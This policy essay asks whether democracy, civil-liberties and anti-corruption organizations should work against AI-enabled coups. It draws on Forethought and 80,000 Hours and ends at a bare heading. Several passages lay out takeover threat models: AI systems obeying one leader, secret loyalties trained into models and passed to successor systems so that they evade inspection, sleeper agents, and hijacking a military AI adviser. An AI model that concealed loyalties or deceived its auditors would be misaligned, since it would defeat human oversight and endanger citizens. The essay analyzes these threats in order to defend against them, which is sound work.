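# Enlisting Democracy and Civil-Liberties Organizations Against AI-Enabled Power Grabs

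## What an AI-enabled power grab is, and who already defends democracy

An AI-enabled power grab is the use of advanced AI by a person or small group to illegitimately take control of a government or other powerful institution. In the past, people who seized power needed soldiers to hold the ministries, officials to carry out decrees, and workers to keep the power stations running, and any of them could refuse. AI systems able to do those jobs would make such refusals matter much less.

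Only a few dozen people at a handful of organizations are trying to reduce this risk, according to *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile by the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours. Thousands of others are already paid to defend courts, elections and individual rights against the people in power, or to study how coups succeed and fail. Whether they could take up the newer risk depends partly on how closely it resembles the dangers they know.

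### Coups, self-coups and backsliding

In a coup, soldiers or other elites seize state power by force or the threat of it. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025), a report from the Oxford research organization Forethought, counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. A coup can involve very few people. Ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana, according to 80,000 Hours, which cites the political scientist Erica De Bruin. A group that small succeeds only if the rest of the army stays out of it.

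In a self-coup, a leader who already holds office illegally extends their power. Scholars also call it an executive coup or, in Spanish, an autogolpe. In April 1992, for example, President Alberto Fujimori of Peru dissolved Congress and suspended the constitution with the army's support.

Democratic backsliding happens more slowly, as an elected government weakens elections, courts and other checks on itself. Hungary after 2010 is the usual European example. Viktor Orbán's party used its two-thirds majority in parliament to vote through a new constitution, redrawn electoral districts and changes to the composition of the constitutional court.

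80,000 Hours considers the line between backsliding and a self-coup blurry and political. A leader can reach the same end point as a self-coup through many steps, each with some legal argument behind it, and his supporters will keep denying that democracy has broken down. An organization that needs to look nonpartisan therefore risks seeming to take sides if it says the line has been crossed.

In an AI-enabled coup, AI systems do much of what human supporters would otherwise have to do to seize control of a state. The examples so far are hypothetical. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a government centralizes AI development, and the president and a few senior officials keep the strongest hacking systems for themselves. When the legislature opposes him, the president hacks the robots that have replaced many of the army's soldiers, disables some of them and uses the rest to impose martial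 law. AI-enabled coups differ from ordinary ones in degree, depending on how many people the plotters can do without. A junta that uses a chatbot to write its propaganda, for example, still needs soldiers.

Extreme power concentration is an outcome in which a very small number of people make all the important decisions, whether or not a coup brought it about. Hadshar, who also wrote the 80,000 Hours profile, described a version without a coup in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025. In that scenario, the United States still holds elections, but small groups inside the parties pick the candidates with the help of biased AI systems that large technology companies run. The winner is whoever promises the best state handouts to a population without jobs, and a few oligarchs settle foreign policy and investment. Nobody has repealed the right to vote, and it is hard to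 say which law anyone has broken.

Conversely, a coup may fall well short of extreme power concentration. No single institution, including the US government, makes all the important decisions today, so 80,000 Hours treats the capture of one government as a possible step toward such concentration. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, sets a demanding three-part test. AI must enable a small group to acquire power, the group must use that power to severely disempower a majority of people, and the arrangement must become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. A junta that falls after two years does not meet the third condition, however brutal it was.

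"Concentration of power" also has an older, milder meaning. The executive summary of the AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* uses it to mean the dominance of today's big technology companies, which already shapes markets and public institutions. Two people can therefore agree that AI concentrates power while one is thinking of a monopoly and the other of a dictatorship.

### Three risk factors

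Forethought's April 2025 analysis concerns AI that surpasses the best human experts in weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and cyber offense, which Forethought said would take capabilities far beyond those of the systems of the time. Forethought expected the number of AI workers to matter as much as their skill. If AI systems came to use computing power as efficiently as a human brain, one company might by 2030 command the equivalent of between 5 million and 50 billion human workers, since software can work all 8,760 hours of the year and an average American works about 1,800. The low end of that range is below the roughly 20 million people who now do research and development worldwide, so much of the argument depends on the middle and upper parts of the range.

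Three things could then turn such a workforce into a means of seizing a state.

#### AI workforces loyal to one leader

The most likely beneficiary of an AI-enabled power grab is a head of state. A president who gives an illegal order today depends on subordinates who may stall, leak it or resign. If AI systems replaced those subordinates, and developers had trained the systems to put the president's instructions first, the order would be carried out.

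Forethought does not expect this to happen by default. Systems for the army and the civil service will attract scrutiny, and many people will press for them to follow the law. But a head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, so he has a respectable reason to ask that military systems obey him. The designers must then decide what a system should do when his orders conflict with the law. In a crisis, with a rival power arming quickly, they may leave that question open. Military AI systems now follow instructions, and their human operators judge whether those instructions are legal. A system that refused an order on legal grounds would depart from that practice, and commanders may not want one.

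Senior officers could exploit the same weakness if they controlled the systems. A coup also does not need a fully automated army, since a few battalions have been enough in the past when the other forces stood aside. 80,000 Hours cites forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus who gave a 30 percent chance that a G20 country would field a fully autonomous lethal weapon system by 2030.

Loyal AI could also speed up backsliding without robot soldiers. Governments hold many legal powers that they rarely use because they lack the staff. With cheap AI labor, a leader could enforce neglected rules in full against his opponents and leave his friends alone. He could also put loyal systems into bodies meant to check him, such as an electoral commission.

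#### Secret loyalties

A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, trained into an AI system, to serve a particular person or group. Government officials or foreign spies might plant one, but Forethought considers the leaders of AI companies the greatest danger because they are closest to the training process.

A secret loyalty could reach the army through several generations of AI systems. A chief executive first replaces the company's engineers with AI systems that obey him, then tells them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation designs its successors and passes the loyalty on, and the army eventually buys military systems descended from it. No employee needs to know about the loyalty. By the time the army's inspectors arrive, the compromised systems may have done a great deal of work to pass the inspection.

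How plausible this is depends on whether outsiders could find the loyalty. Researchers have built "sleeper agents", AI models that conceal a goal until they can act on it, and Forethought takes these as proof of concept. 80,000 Hours agrees, but adds that the hidden objectives in such demonstrations are still very basic and easy to detect. It also sees reasons for optimism about harder cases. Testers can put a model through a vast range of situations and examine its internal workings, and they may find evidence in the training data if planting a loyalty takes unusual data. The reasons for pessimism are mostly institutional. A company may refuse auditors the access they need, and if it is far ahead of its rivals, outsiders may lack the tools to check its work. Detection therefore depends partly on who has the legal right to inspect a model, a question more familiar to lawyers than how neural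 networks work.

#### Exclusive access to the strongest systems

In the remaining case, a few people can use AI abilities that others lack, and the AI need not be loyal to anyone in particular. Company leaders, senior government officials, and military officers with the right clearances are all well placed to get this access.

AI companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them. That lead matters little while progress is slow, but it could matter a great deal once AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Companies will also restrict access to the most dangerous abilities for good safety reasons, and a chief executive or president may be able to insist on an exemption. Automation would also leave fewer research staff who know what the newest model can do. Those few could hide how capable it is, because according to Forethought, no rule as of April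 2025 required companies to disclose the abilities of models they used only internally.

Some of these paths are exotic, such as an executive secretly designing and manufacturing a drone army. Others look more like ordinary politics. A head of state with sole use of a superhuman strategist could win landslides and find loopholes in the constitution. In Forethought's military scenario, most personnel have come to rely on one AI system for advice. A handful of officers use advanced hacking tools to break into it, then use it to tell everyone at once that the coup has broad support and is already over. Because personnel believe the message, no resistance forms, and the coup succeeds even though the army has not fully automated its forces.

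Limiting who can use a dangerous AI ability helps a company keep it from terrorists, but it also helps someone plotting a coup, who wants few others to have access. Forethought recommends sharing such abilities with several independent parties under monitoring, and never leaving them with only one.

AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), a podcast interview with the report's first author, pairs perpetrators and methods in much the same way. It links executive coups to loyal AI and exclusive access, and corporate coups to secret loyalties. In practice, the methods reinforce one another. A chief executive whose AI workforce openly obeys him can use it to plant hidden loyalties in later systems, and a president with exclusive access can ask his AI advisers how to get obedient systems into the army.

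### How many people work on the risk

The few dozen people counted by 80,000 Hours are everyone its staff knew to be working to reduce extreme power concentration driven by AI, whether through coups or through economic and informational routes. The count includes people who work on the subject part time; fewer do so full time. It is undated, though a nearby sentence about grants refers to September 2025. The profile also lists six organizations: Forethought, Redwood Research, Apollo Research, the Institute for Law & AI, the Future of Life Institute, and the Future of Life Foundation. The list includes groups that have only worked on the problem in the past or shown interest in it, so their combined staff is a poor measure of the field's size.

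An informal 2026 estimate from inside the field is lower, at perhaps a dozen people. It is based mainly on Forethought, Formation Research and EuroSafeAI, and counts only people who work full time on extreme power concentration. The two estimates are compatible because the earlier one includes part-time work. It is more telling that only Forethought appears on both lists.

Both figures are impressions from people who would like to see the field grow. The sources overlap, since Hadshar co-wrote the Forethought report and wrote the 80,000 Hours profile. Stead and Hobbs, who also say that relatively few organizations work on the problem, thank her for comments on their draft. Someone at a defense ministry or a law school, unknown to these authors, may be working on military command rules that bear directly on coups. Even if the true figures were twice as high, the field would still be very small.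 Forethought invited people to respond to its *Expression of interest (power concentration)*, which closed on 1 February 2026, even if they lacked the right expertise or any concrete idea of what to do.

### Five kinds of potential ally

80,000 Hours acknowledges that many people in governments, the legal system, universities and civil society work against more moderate concentrations of power, but doesn't estimate how many. Five groups among them matter most here.

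Rule-of-law litigators take governments to court when officials exceed their powers. One example is Protect Democracy, a US nonprofit that former White House lawyers founded in the months after the 2016 election. It usually works through lawsuits, but it also drafts legislation to limit what a president can do.

Civil-liberties organizations defend individual rights such as privacy, speech and due process, chiefly against the state. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), founded in 1920, brings constitutional cases, lobbies legislatures and uses public-records requests to find out what agencies are doing. It has long worked on surveillance issues, including the kind of surveillance that a loyal AI workforce would make cheap.

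Election-protection groups try to make sure eligible people can vote and officials count the votes honestly. In the United States, the Election Protection coalition, led by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, runs a telephone hotline for voters and sends volunteers to polling places. These groups organize their work around the election calendar and a known set of officials.

Anti-corruption groups look for officials who use public office for private ends. Transparency International has its secretariat in Berlin and chapters in about a hundred countries. It publishes a yearly index of perceived corruption, presses for disclosure laws and gives legal advice to people who report wrongdoing. Procurement is a constant concern for such groups, and it is also how an army would acquire its AI systems.

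Political scientists who study coups compile records of coup attempts, compare the governments that survived with those that fell, and interview participants where they can, but they do not campaign. De Bruin's book *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020) examines coup-proofing, the measures that make a coup harder, and in particular dividing armed force among bodies that check one another.

Most of Forethought's recommendations are for AI developers and governments. It leaves independent actors to design and advocate rules for the use of AI, develop better technical safeguards and build a consensus that the risk is real. The first four groups do advocacy and consensus-building every day, but they mostly lack the ability to develop technical safeguards. The scholars have already had some contact with the field. De Bruin commented on the Forethought report, as did Taeko Hiroi, who has studied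 what triggers coups, and Robert Kaufman, co-author of a 2021 book on backsliding.

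## The case for bringing existing organizations in

Forethought ends its report by urging everyone committed to democracy and freedom to make preventing AI-enabled coups a top priority. Protect Democracy, the ACLU and similar groups employ many such people. The case for enlisting them is that the risk is serious, very few people work on it, and these groups have mandates, court experience, members and a public standing that a new field cannot build quickly. Many of the proposed safeguards are laws, contracts or institutional rules, which these groups know how to write and defend, so redirecting a modest amount of their effort could achieve a great deal.

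### Who makes the case

Davidson came close to a direct appeal on the AXRP podcast. He called for a consensus across society, especially among "the checks and balances parts", that AI should follow the law, that elected officials should not use it to increase their partisan power, and that military systems should report to many people. Forethought hopes independent actors will help, but it does not name any organizations among them.

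Other writers do call on civil society, but to address different dangers. *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026), which concerns corporate power over users, argues that a few private firms now write the rules of the AI systems people live with, and that civil society should build the alternative. It favors civil society over universities on the grounds that the AI industry increasingly funds universities and that only an independent founder can write rules that bind the powerful.

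A report from the National Endowment for Democracy, a US foundation that supports democracy groups abroad, says civil society, including privacy, human-rights and free-expression groups, has a crucial role in resisting authoritarian surveillance. *AI and Civil Society*, from the global civil society alliance CIVICUS, suggests forming broad coalitions to press governments and technology companies over AI-powered surveillance, censorship and disinformation.

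A proposal that the ACLU assign lawyers to the threat of AI-enabled coups therefore combines the danger Forethought describes with other writers' choice of who should resist it. 80,000 Hours does not go that far, and for now advises most people to bear the risk in mind rather than work on it directly.

### How serious and how neglected

Forethought considers the risk alarmingly high if nobody intervenes, but believes countermeasures could make it very low. It bases this view on what advanced AI would make possible, and makes no claim about how many leaders would try to seize power. A reader who doubts that such AI is coming soon therefore has less reason to worry.

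Expert opinion on that question is unsettled. In a 2023 survey that both organizations cite, AI researchers gave a 50 percent chance that AI could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. They gave the same chance for the automation of every occupation by 2116. The two answers are hard to reconcile, and both predate most of the systems now in use.

Some versions of the risk require less dramatic AI progress. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that a head of state could make military AI personally loyal to him even if several companies had equally good systems and progress was fairly gradual. This would require a government that was already backsliding and AI companies that failed to agree to refuse him. Rule-of-law groups already watch for backsliding.

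There is also an argument for acting early. *Democracy Dies in Data Centers*, an article in the Georgetown Security Studies Review, argues that AI will probably concentrate wealth as it replaces human labor and leave civil society less able to resist. If so, organizations that wait for an undeniable case will have less leverage when it comes. Forethought likewise wants safeguards in place by the time AI systems can meaningfully help with a coup.

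Little money is available for work on AI-enabled power concentration. As of September 2025, 80,000 Hours knew of only one public grant round on it, a $4 million program, although private funders had more available. Hadshar thinks the problem is so much more neglected than human extinction from AI that work on it could be competitive even if the problem were a hundredth as important.

That comparison matters to someone choosing between AI risks, but a civil-liberties group has to compare the new work with its present cases, whose clients need help now. Still, a small shift in staff could greatly enlarge the field. If democracy and civil-liberties groups employed 5,000 people in total, and one in a hundred took up the risk, they would add 50 people to a field of a few dozen. Whether those 50 could do anything useful depends on what they know.

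### What the organizations would bring

An existing organization's mandate and members can help it bring lawsuits. Under a 1977 US Supreme Court test, an association can sue on behalf of its members if at least one of them could have sued alone, the interest at stake is relevant to the association's purpose, and individual members do not need to take part in the case. The ACLU has more than a million members and a purpose broad enough to cover most abuses of state power. A research group with no members generally cannot sue this way.

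Some of these groups have also fought governments over secret technical programs. In 2013, Edward Snowden's leaks revealed that the National Security Agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. The ACLU sued, and in 2015 a federal appeals court held that Congress had not authorized the program. A case about an undisclosed government AI system could raise similar problems of secrecy and statutory authority, and might also depend on a leak.

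The groups' vocabulary is useful too. Davidson finds that talk of coups sounds extreme in many settings and seems to accuse particular people, so he suggests speaking of checks and balances, the rule of law and democratic robustness. Democracy-protection organizations already use these terms, and legislators are used to hearing them from these groups. A new organization using the same terms would still have to show that it was not a front for an AI company or a political party.

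These organizations are not rich or technically strong. *AI and Democracy* (George and Klaus 2026), a survey of the field for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, finds that projects led by policymakers or technology firms tend to have the resources and capacity for innovation to achieve larger effects faster. Civil society projects are at a disadvantage in this respect. Enlisting these organizations therefore makes most sense for work that depends more on legal skill and public trust than on engineering.

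### Which safeguards they could work on

Forethought and 80,000 Hours propose a long list of safeguards without assigning them to particular organizations. The table matches the main safeguards with the kinds of groups whose current skills are closest to those needed, and lists the work that only people with access to an AI laboratory could do.

| Safeguard | Groups with relevant skills | Work that needs laboratory access |
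|---|---|---|
| Terms in government AI contracts | Rule-of-law lawyers to draft terms; anti-corruption groups to monitor purchases | Checking that the system behaves as the contract requires |
| Limits on official use | Rule-of-law and civil-liberties groups, through legislation and lawsuits | Building limits into systems and reviewing usage logs |
| Shared access for legislatures and auditors | Groups that lobby legislatures, to secure a legal right of access | Providing the access and running the audits |
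| Transparency duties | Civil-liberties and anti-corruption groups that work on disclosure laws | Verifying what companies disclose |
| Whistleblower protection | Anti-corruption groups and employment lawyers | Setting up internal reporting channels |
| Law-following AI | Constitutional lawyers and legal scholars, to specify what the system should obey | Training and testing the model |
| Audits for secret loyalties | Legislative advocates, to make audits compulsory | Nearly all of the technical work |

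Contracts look like the best place to start. Forethought thinks they are relatively practical and could address a significant part of the risk, because a government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms of service on its own. The terms could, for example, forbid partisan use or require the supplier to take precautions against tampering. Davidson wants people to draft such contracts in detail, and to find out who has legal authority over buying automated military systems and who would normally have a say in their design.

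A lawyer could begin that research without examining a model's internals. Anti-corruption groups also have a precedent for monitoring the purchase itself. Transparency International has long promoted integrity pacts, in which a public agency and its bidders accept outside monitoring of a contract. But strict terms protect little unless rival companies insist on similar ones, because a government can go to another supplier.

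Limits on how officials use AI need legislation as well as contracts. Forethought proposes that government AI should serve only legitimate state functions and should not consolidate the power of ruling officials, and that no one person should control enough military AI to stage a coup. Orders could pass through several officers, or require approval from several senior officials, possibly with a judicial veto. More tentatively, it suggests banning fully autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens.

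The Hatch Act of 1939, which restricts political activity by US federal employees, is a partial model for the rule against partisan use. Ethics groups file complaints when they think officials have broken it. Somebody would have to work out an equivalent for software that drafts rules, selects people for tax audits or advises an electoral commission. Election-protection groups could help with the electoral software, but most of the other safeguards are far from their usual work.

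Shared access and transparency would give more people a chance to notice signs of a power grab. Forethought wants developers to disclose what their AI systems can do, including systems used only internally, as well as who uses them and with how much computing power. Where full publication would be dangerous, it still wants developers to inform many employees, executive officials, legislators from all major parties, and expert auditors. Civil society representatives and journalists are a lower priority and would receive information where possible. A civil society group that takes up the issue could press for more dependable access.

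Hadshar would also give legislatures, courts and investigative journalists access to the best AI systems, so that the executive does not have them to itself. Advocates can win a legal right to access, but using it takes technical skill. Forethought cites an experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues in which teams searched a model for a hidden objective. Teams that could examine the training data found it, but a team that could only query the model did not. Advocates should therefore press for auditors to have deep access, since a weak right of inspection might reveal nothing.

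Whistleblower protection is the closest fit for existing organizations. Forethought asks for secure reporting channels and protection from retaliation, and Davidson urges AI lab employees to decide in advance what would make them speak out. Groups that advise whistleblowers have long experience with both problems. But whistleblower protection becomes less useful as AI replaces the employees who might rely on it. To address this, Forethought proposes that AI systems alert independent parties when someone asks for help with a coup, but only developers can build that capability.

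### Law-following AI

The most ambitious legal safeguard is law-following AI, which Cullen O'Keefe and others at the Institute for Law & AI proposed in *Law-Following AI: Designing AI Agents to Obey Human Laws*. Developers would train AI systems to obey the law even when the person instructing them wants something illegal. Officials today can refuse an unlawful order, and a law-following system would refuse it too, so automating their work would not remove that check. Hadshar regards this as a good, robust policy for government systems in particular.

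Developers would do the engineering, but they would first have to answer a hard legal question about whose reading of the law the system should follow. On AXRP, Davidson and the host, Daniel Filan, discussed a case in which California tries to secede, with wide support but illegally. An automated army would have to back one side or stay out, and its designers would have decided which in advance, perhaps without meaning to. Davidson suggested that the system could predict how the Supreme Court would rule if its judges were acting reasonably. Without that condition, judges who had joined a plot could order the system to help.

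Filan also worried about fixing too much in place. The letter of the law is often unclear, and people in an authoritarian country may have good reason to break away illegally. Civil-liberties lawyers would recognize this problem from defending civil-rights protesters who broke segregation laws. They could help decide which unlawful acts an AI system must never assist and where it should leave room for dissent.

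AI that follows the law would do little to stop a leader who changes the law first. In Orbán's Hungary, such a system would presumably have carried out the new constitution. Forethought also notes that some dangerous acts, such as inserting a secret loyalty, may not be illegal and would need a separate prohibition. Law-following AI therefore depends on people outside the laboratories to keep the laws worth following. This is a strong argument for involving rule-of-law groups, and a reason not to expect the technology to replace their work.

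### Who would join a coalition

Proponents expect such groups to find many allies. 80,000 Hours argues that preventing AI-enabled power concentration is in almost everyone's interest, including that of most powerful people, who could lose everything to a rival. Forethought makes a veil-of-ignorance argument that a leader who did not know who would be in a position to seize power would want strong protections against anyone doing so. If enough powerful people agreed on this now, they could keep one another in check.

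A president knows he is the president, and the head of the leading AI company knows how far ahead it is, so neither is choosing from behind a veil of ignorance. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that those who stand to gain are mostly powerful already and could obscure what they are doing. In her interview, Hadshar was not willing to bet on people suddenly becoming sensible once they saw how bad the outcome would be. A shared interest makes a coalition possible, but somebody has to organize it before it is obvious who will win.

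A varied coalition could also catch a problem that specialists might miss, which is that a safeguard against one kind of power grab can make another easier. For instance, closer government oversight of AI companies makes a corporate coup harder but may help officials who want power for themselves. A coalition would be more likely to notice this if it included both civil-liberties groups, which are quick to see the dangers of a stronger state, and anti-monopoly groups, which are alert to corporate power.

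Advocates of a broad front against the AI companies also cite the case of Standard Oil. Journalists such as Ida Tarbell helped turn American opinion against the company in the early 1900s, and the Supreme Court upheld its breakup in 1911. Public pressure mattered, but it worked through a government willing to sue. The suit took more than four years, and Forethought points out that antitrust cases are often slow and that US law permits a monopoly that does not behave anticompetitively. The precedent is also much weaker if the person seizing power is the head of government, because nobody could count on his Justice Department to bring the case.

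### Does a broad mandate lead to action?

The argument is weakest where it assumes that a group opposed to abuses of power will act on this one. Hadshar values existing work on antitrust and equality and considers it relevant, but she does not expect the people doing it to turn naturally to checks designed for AI. She thinks law-following AI, audits for secret loyalties and stronger security inside laboratories are unlikely to come about without dedicated effort. She says government use of AI already gets plenty of attention, but mostly from people who examine one deployment at a time or don't consider the most extreme risks.

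Her doubt is a prediction by someone inside the dedicated field, and it has at least one good counterexample. Protect Democracy's *AI Democracy Action Lab* warns that AI could consolidate power if leaders use it to justify removing checks and balances and the people who staff them. Like Forethought, it notes that a president today needs a long chain of people to carry out a repressive program. A democracy group has already adopted the central idea, at least where the threat comes from a head of government.

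The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, has published an essay on AI agents, which are systems that can carry out tasks with some independence. The essay shows that the institute is interested in advanced AI, though publishing an essay is a much smaller commitment than running a campaign.

Surveys of the wider field support Hadshar's view. George and Klaus sort work on AI and democracy into elections, citizen deliberation, government services, and social cohesion and rights. They have no category for the seizure of power, and they largely exclude security and geopolitics. The Packard Foundation's *AI and Democracy* (2026) has a section on AI and asymmetric power, but it is less than a page long. The Ash Center's *How AI Can Support Democracy Movements* (2025) describes civil society groups, with some exceptions, as slow to think strategically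 about AI.

The evidence suggests that their mandates lead groups to focus on the parts of the risk that resemble their existing work. A rule-of-law group may well challenge a president who replaces civil servants with obedient software. But it has little reason to ask who reviewed the code used to train that software, unless someone who specializes in AI-enabled power grabs explains why that matters.

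## The case that work on present harms comes first

Many people in civil society would defend leaving AI training code to others. They argue that AI already concentrates power in companies and governments, that they can name the people it hurts, and that the way to prevent a later seizure of power is to win today's fights over surveillance, government data and corporate dominance. Present harms are the damage AI already does or enables, including surveillance, biased decisions and deceptive election content. Some of these people also object to talk of superhuman systems, which they think flatters the companies and diverts attention from people who need help now.

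### Power that companies already hold

The AI Now Institute, a US research group critical of the technology industry, made the case against AI companies in its 2025 report *Artificial Power*. The report first argues that, before the current boom, a few technology companies already had the enormous amounts of data and computing power that large models need. By 2025 the main developers were Microsoft, Google, Meta, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic, but OpenAI was backed by Microsoft, and Anthropic by Amazon and Google. Newcomers also needed the older companies to reach customers. AI Now points out that OpenAI offered to buy Google's Chrome browser when the US government was asking a court to make Google sell it.

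Banks, employers, police forces and immigration agencies use AI to judge people who often don't know about it and can't opt out or appeal. According to AI Now, more than a decade of evidence shows that these systems strengthen the institutions using them and leave everyone else less secure. *Democratization in the age of artificial intelligence* (2024) describes technology corporations as a "quasi-governing class" with political power but no democratic legitimacy. It attributes that power to their use of personal data to tailor content and decisions to individuals.

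AI Now wants strict limits on the most harmful uses of AI, stronger antitrust and privacy enforcement, and an end to companies evaluating their own products. It considers worker organizing the clearest way to protect public institutions from capture, because organized workers can influence how their employers use AI. As evidence that the companies can lose, it cites the 2024 and 2025 rulings that Google held illegal monopolies in search and advertising.

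None of these measures depends on AI becoming much more capable. AI Now regards artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, as a vague idea that makes the industry's plans look inevitable and helps it deflect criticism. It also emphasizes that AI systems invent facts and fail at basic tasks, but it was judging the products of early 2025, which are weak evidence about later ones. If AI became as capable as Forethought expects, ownership would matter even more, so AI Now could be right to worry about who controls AI even if it is wrong about the technology.

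### Is a self-coup already under way?

Nathalie Maréchal of Northeastern University blames the government as well as the companies in *Tech Policy Is on the Front Line of Fascism vs. Democracy*, an essay Tech Policy Press published in May 2026. She refers to President Donald Trump's "ongoing autogolpe", or self-coup, and calls AI both the motive and the instrument of authoritarian consolidation in the United States.

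In her account, some technology billionaires turned to Trump because democratic governments had begun to regulate them. Her main example is the investor Marc Andreessen, who listed the Biden administration's efforts to regulate AI among his reasons for changing sides.

Maréchal uses a policy that sounds harmless, requiring websites to check their users' ages, to show how technology can become a political instrument. Sites can check ages by collecting identity documents or scanning faces. Without a strong national privacy law, that data can end up with data brokers, from whom government agencies already buy information they would otherwise need a subpoena to get. Officials could then use the data against political opponents. She thinks advocates could debate age checks on their merits under a government that respected people's rights, but not under the present one.

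Maréchal's argument partly resembles Forethought's. She believes the central aim behind the enthusiasm for AI is to eliminate the need for labor, and she asks what will happen to everyone else when the owners of capital no longer need them as workers. Forethought asks a similar question about rulers who no longer need soldiers and officials. But Maréchal broadly agrees with the view that AI is a normal technology, and sees the danger in the wealth and ideology of the people who control it.

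She uses the word autogolpe without setting out a case for it. Corey Brettschneider, a political scientist at Brown University, also called the opening of Trump's second term a self-coup, in Democracy Docket's *Trump’s First 100 Days*. Other scholars alarmed by the same events prefer different terms. Carrier and Carothers (2025), in *U.S. Democratic Backsliding in Comparative Perspective*, call them executive aggrandizement, in which an elected leader accumulates power step by step, as opposed to a coup or other abrupt takeover. They compared the United States with seven other backsliding countries, including Hungary, India and Türkiye. They found that Trump was moving faster than most of those countries' leaders had, but that the damage was not yet as severe as in most of the other countries.

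In *Is Elon Musk taking over the US government?*, Morgenbesser (2025) considered the terms "coup" and "self-coup" to describe the work of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting office associated with Musk. He settled on "state capture", which means that political actors take the state's resources for their own ends.

Michigan Public's *Concerns over autocracy in the U.S. continue to grow* (2026) reports a wider split over the state of American democracy. Staffan Lindberg, founding director of the V-Dem Institute, which monitors democracy worldwide, said the United States had become an electoral autocracy. The Harvard political scientist Steven Levitsky saw a mild and reversible form of competitive authoritarianism, in which elections continue but the ruling party tilts them. Kurt Weyland of the University of Texas was increasingly confident that American institutions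 could withstand Trump. The law professor Jonathan Turley saw legitimate complaints behind the president's pressure on universities and news organizations, though he did not defend every method.

The midterm elections of November 2026 gave the less alarmed side new evidence. The Democrats won both houses of Congress, and Trump said he would accept the results. "The system held," the political scientist Brendan Nyhan said in *American democracy was a big winner in the midterms* (Langfitt, 2026). A White House spokeswoman called that report ridiculous and said Trump had done more than any other president for free and fair elections. The economist Tyler Cowen went further than Nyhan and wrote that democracy had never been under threat during the election cycle.

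In *The new consensus about Trump and democracy is wrong*, Beauchamp (2026) replies to Cowen that Trump did much of what Cowen had thought impossible, including getting the Justice Department to do what he wanted. Beauchamp had long argued that Trump was trying to seize authoritarian power and failing.

It is easier to show that the administration broke the law than that it carried out a self-coup. Carrier and Carothers report that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found three violations of the law against withholding money Congress has approved. But a president who loses both houses in an election and accepts the result remains subject to other institutions. "Backsliding" therefore fits the evidence better than "self-coup", although a failed self-coup could look much the same.

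An organization in the middle of litigation over present harms would need a very good reason to reassign its lawyers. Levitsky credits lawyers and the courts with blocking many of the administration's attempts to gain an advantage in the midterms. McFaul's *Democracy in America Bent but Did Not Break* names Protect Democracy and the ACLU among the groups that took such fights to court.

### Do distant risks crowd out present ones?

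Critics of the focus on long-term AI risk often argue that present harms deserve priority, and that talk of distant risks makes those harms worse by drawing attention away from them. A 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature*, which *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) quotes and disputes, urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. At an international summit on AI safety that November, US Vice President Kamala Harris asked whether it was not "existential for his family" when a young father is wrongfully imprisoned because of biased facial recognition.

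Maréchal complains that effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do the most good with its resources, flood technology policy with money and fund many think tanks. She groups their ideology with that of people who want to build superhuman AI as fast as possible, though she acknowledges that the two camps are political rivals.

The charge of flattering the companies only partly applies to the field devoted to AI-enabled power grabs. Forethought assumes that the companies' products will become extraordinarily powerful, which helps the companies promote them. But it also treats the companies' own leaders as the people most likely to plant secret loyalties.

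*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into steps. In one version, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, which draws attention away from present harms. The paper gives a simpler explanation for the first step, which is that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the faster development then made people worry about existential risk. It also doubts that more investment necessarily means less attention to present harms. But it accepts that technology executives could distract from those harms by resisting regulation while promising to regulate themselves.

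Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim on the public in three online survey experiments between February and June 2024. The 10,800 participants included 3,000 Americans in Study 1, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in Study 2, and 4,800 Americans in Study 3. The researchers balanced the samples for gender and political ideology.

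Each treatment group read five news headlines with their opening text. One group read about existential risks, another about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, and a third about the benefits of AI. A control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the results.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later studies they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. The table gives the estimated effect of the existential-risk headlines. The p-values are adjusted because the researchers tested many hypotheses at once, and a value below 0.05 conventionally counts as statistically significant.

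| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
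| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If the distraction claim were right, the headlines should have lowered the ratings for immediate risks. Six of the seven estimates for those risks are positive, though only one is significant. The seventh is the 0.42-point drop in Study 2, which narrowly missed significance and did not recur in the larger Study 3. Study 3 was not an exact repeat, because it had no British participants and asked people to rate every statement instead of one chosen at random. Its participants also considered AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

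This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people stop caring about bias or job losses. It is weaker evidence about the effect of years of news coverage. None of the headlines was about a president or chief executive using AI to seize power. Such a story might increase concern about surveillance, since surveillance would be one of the leader's tools.

### Attention, time and money

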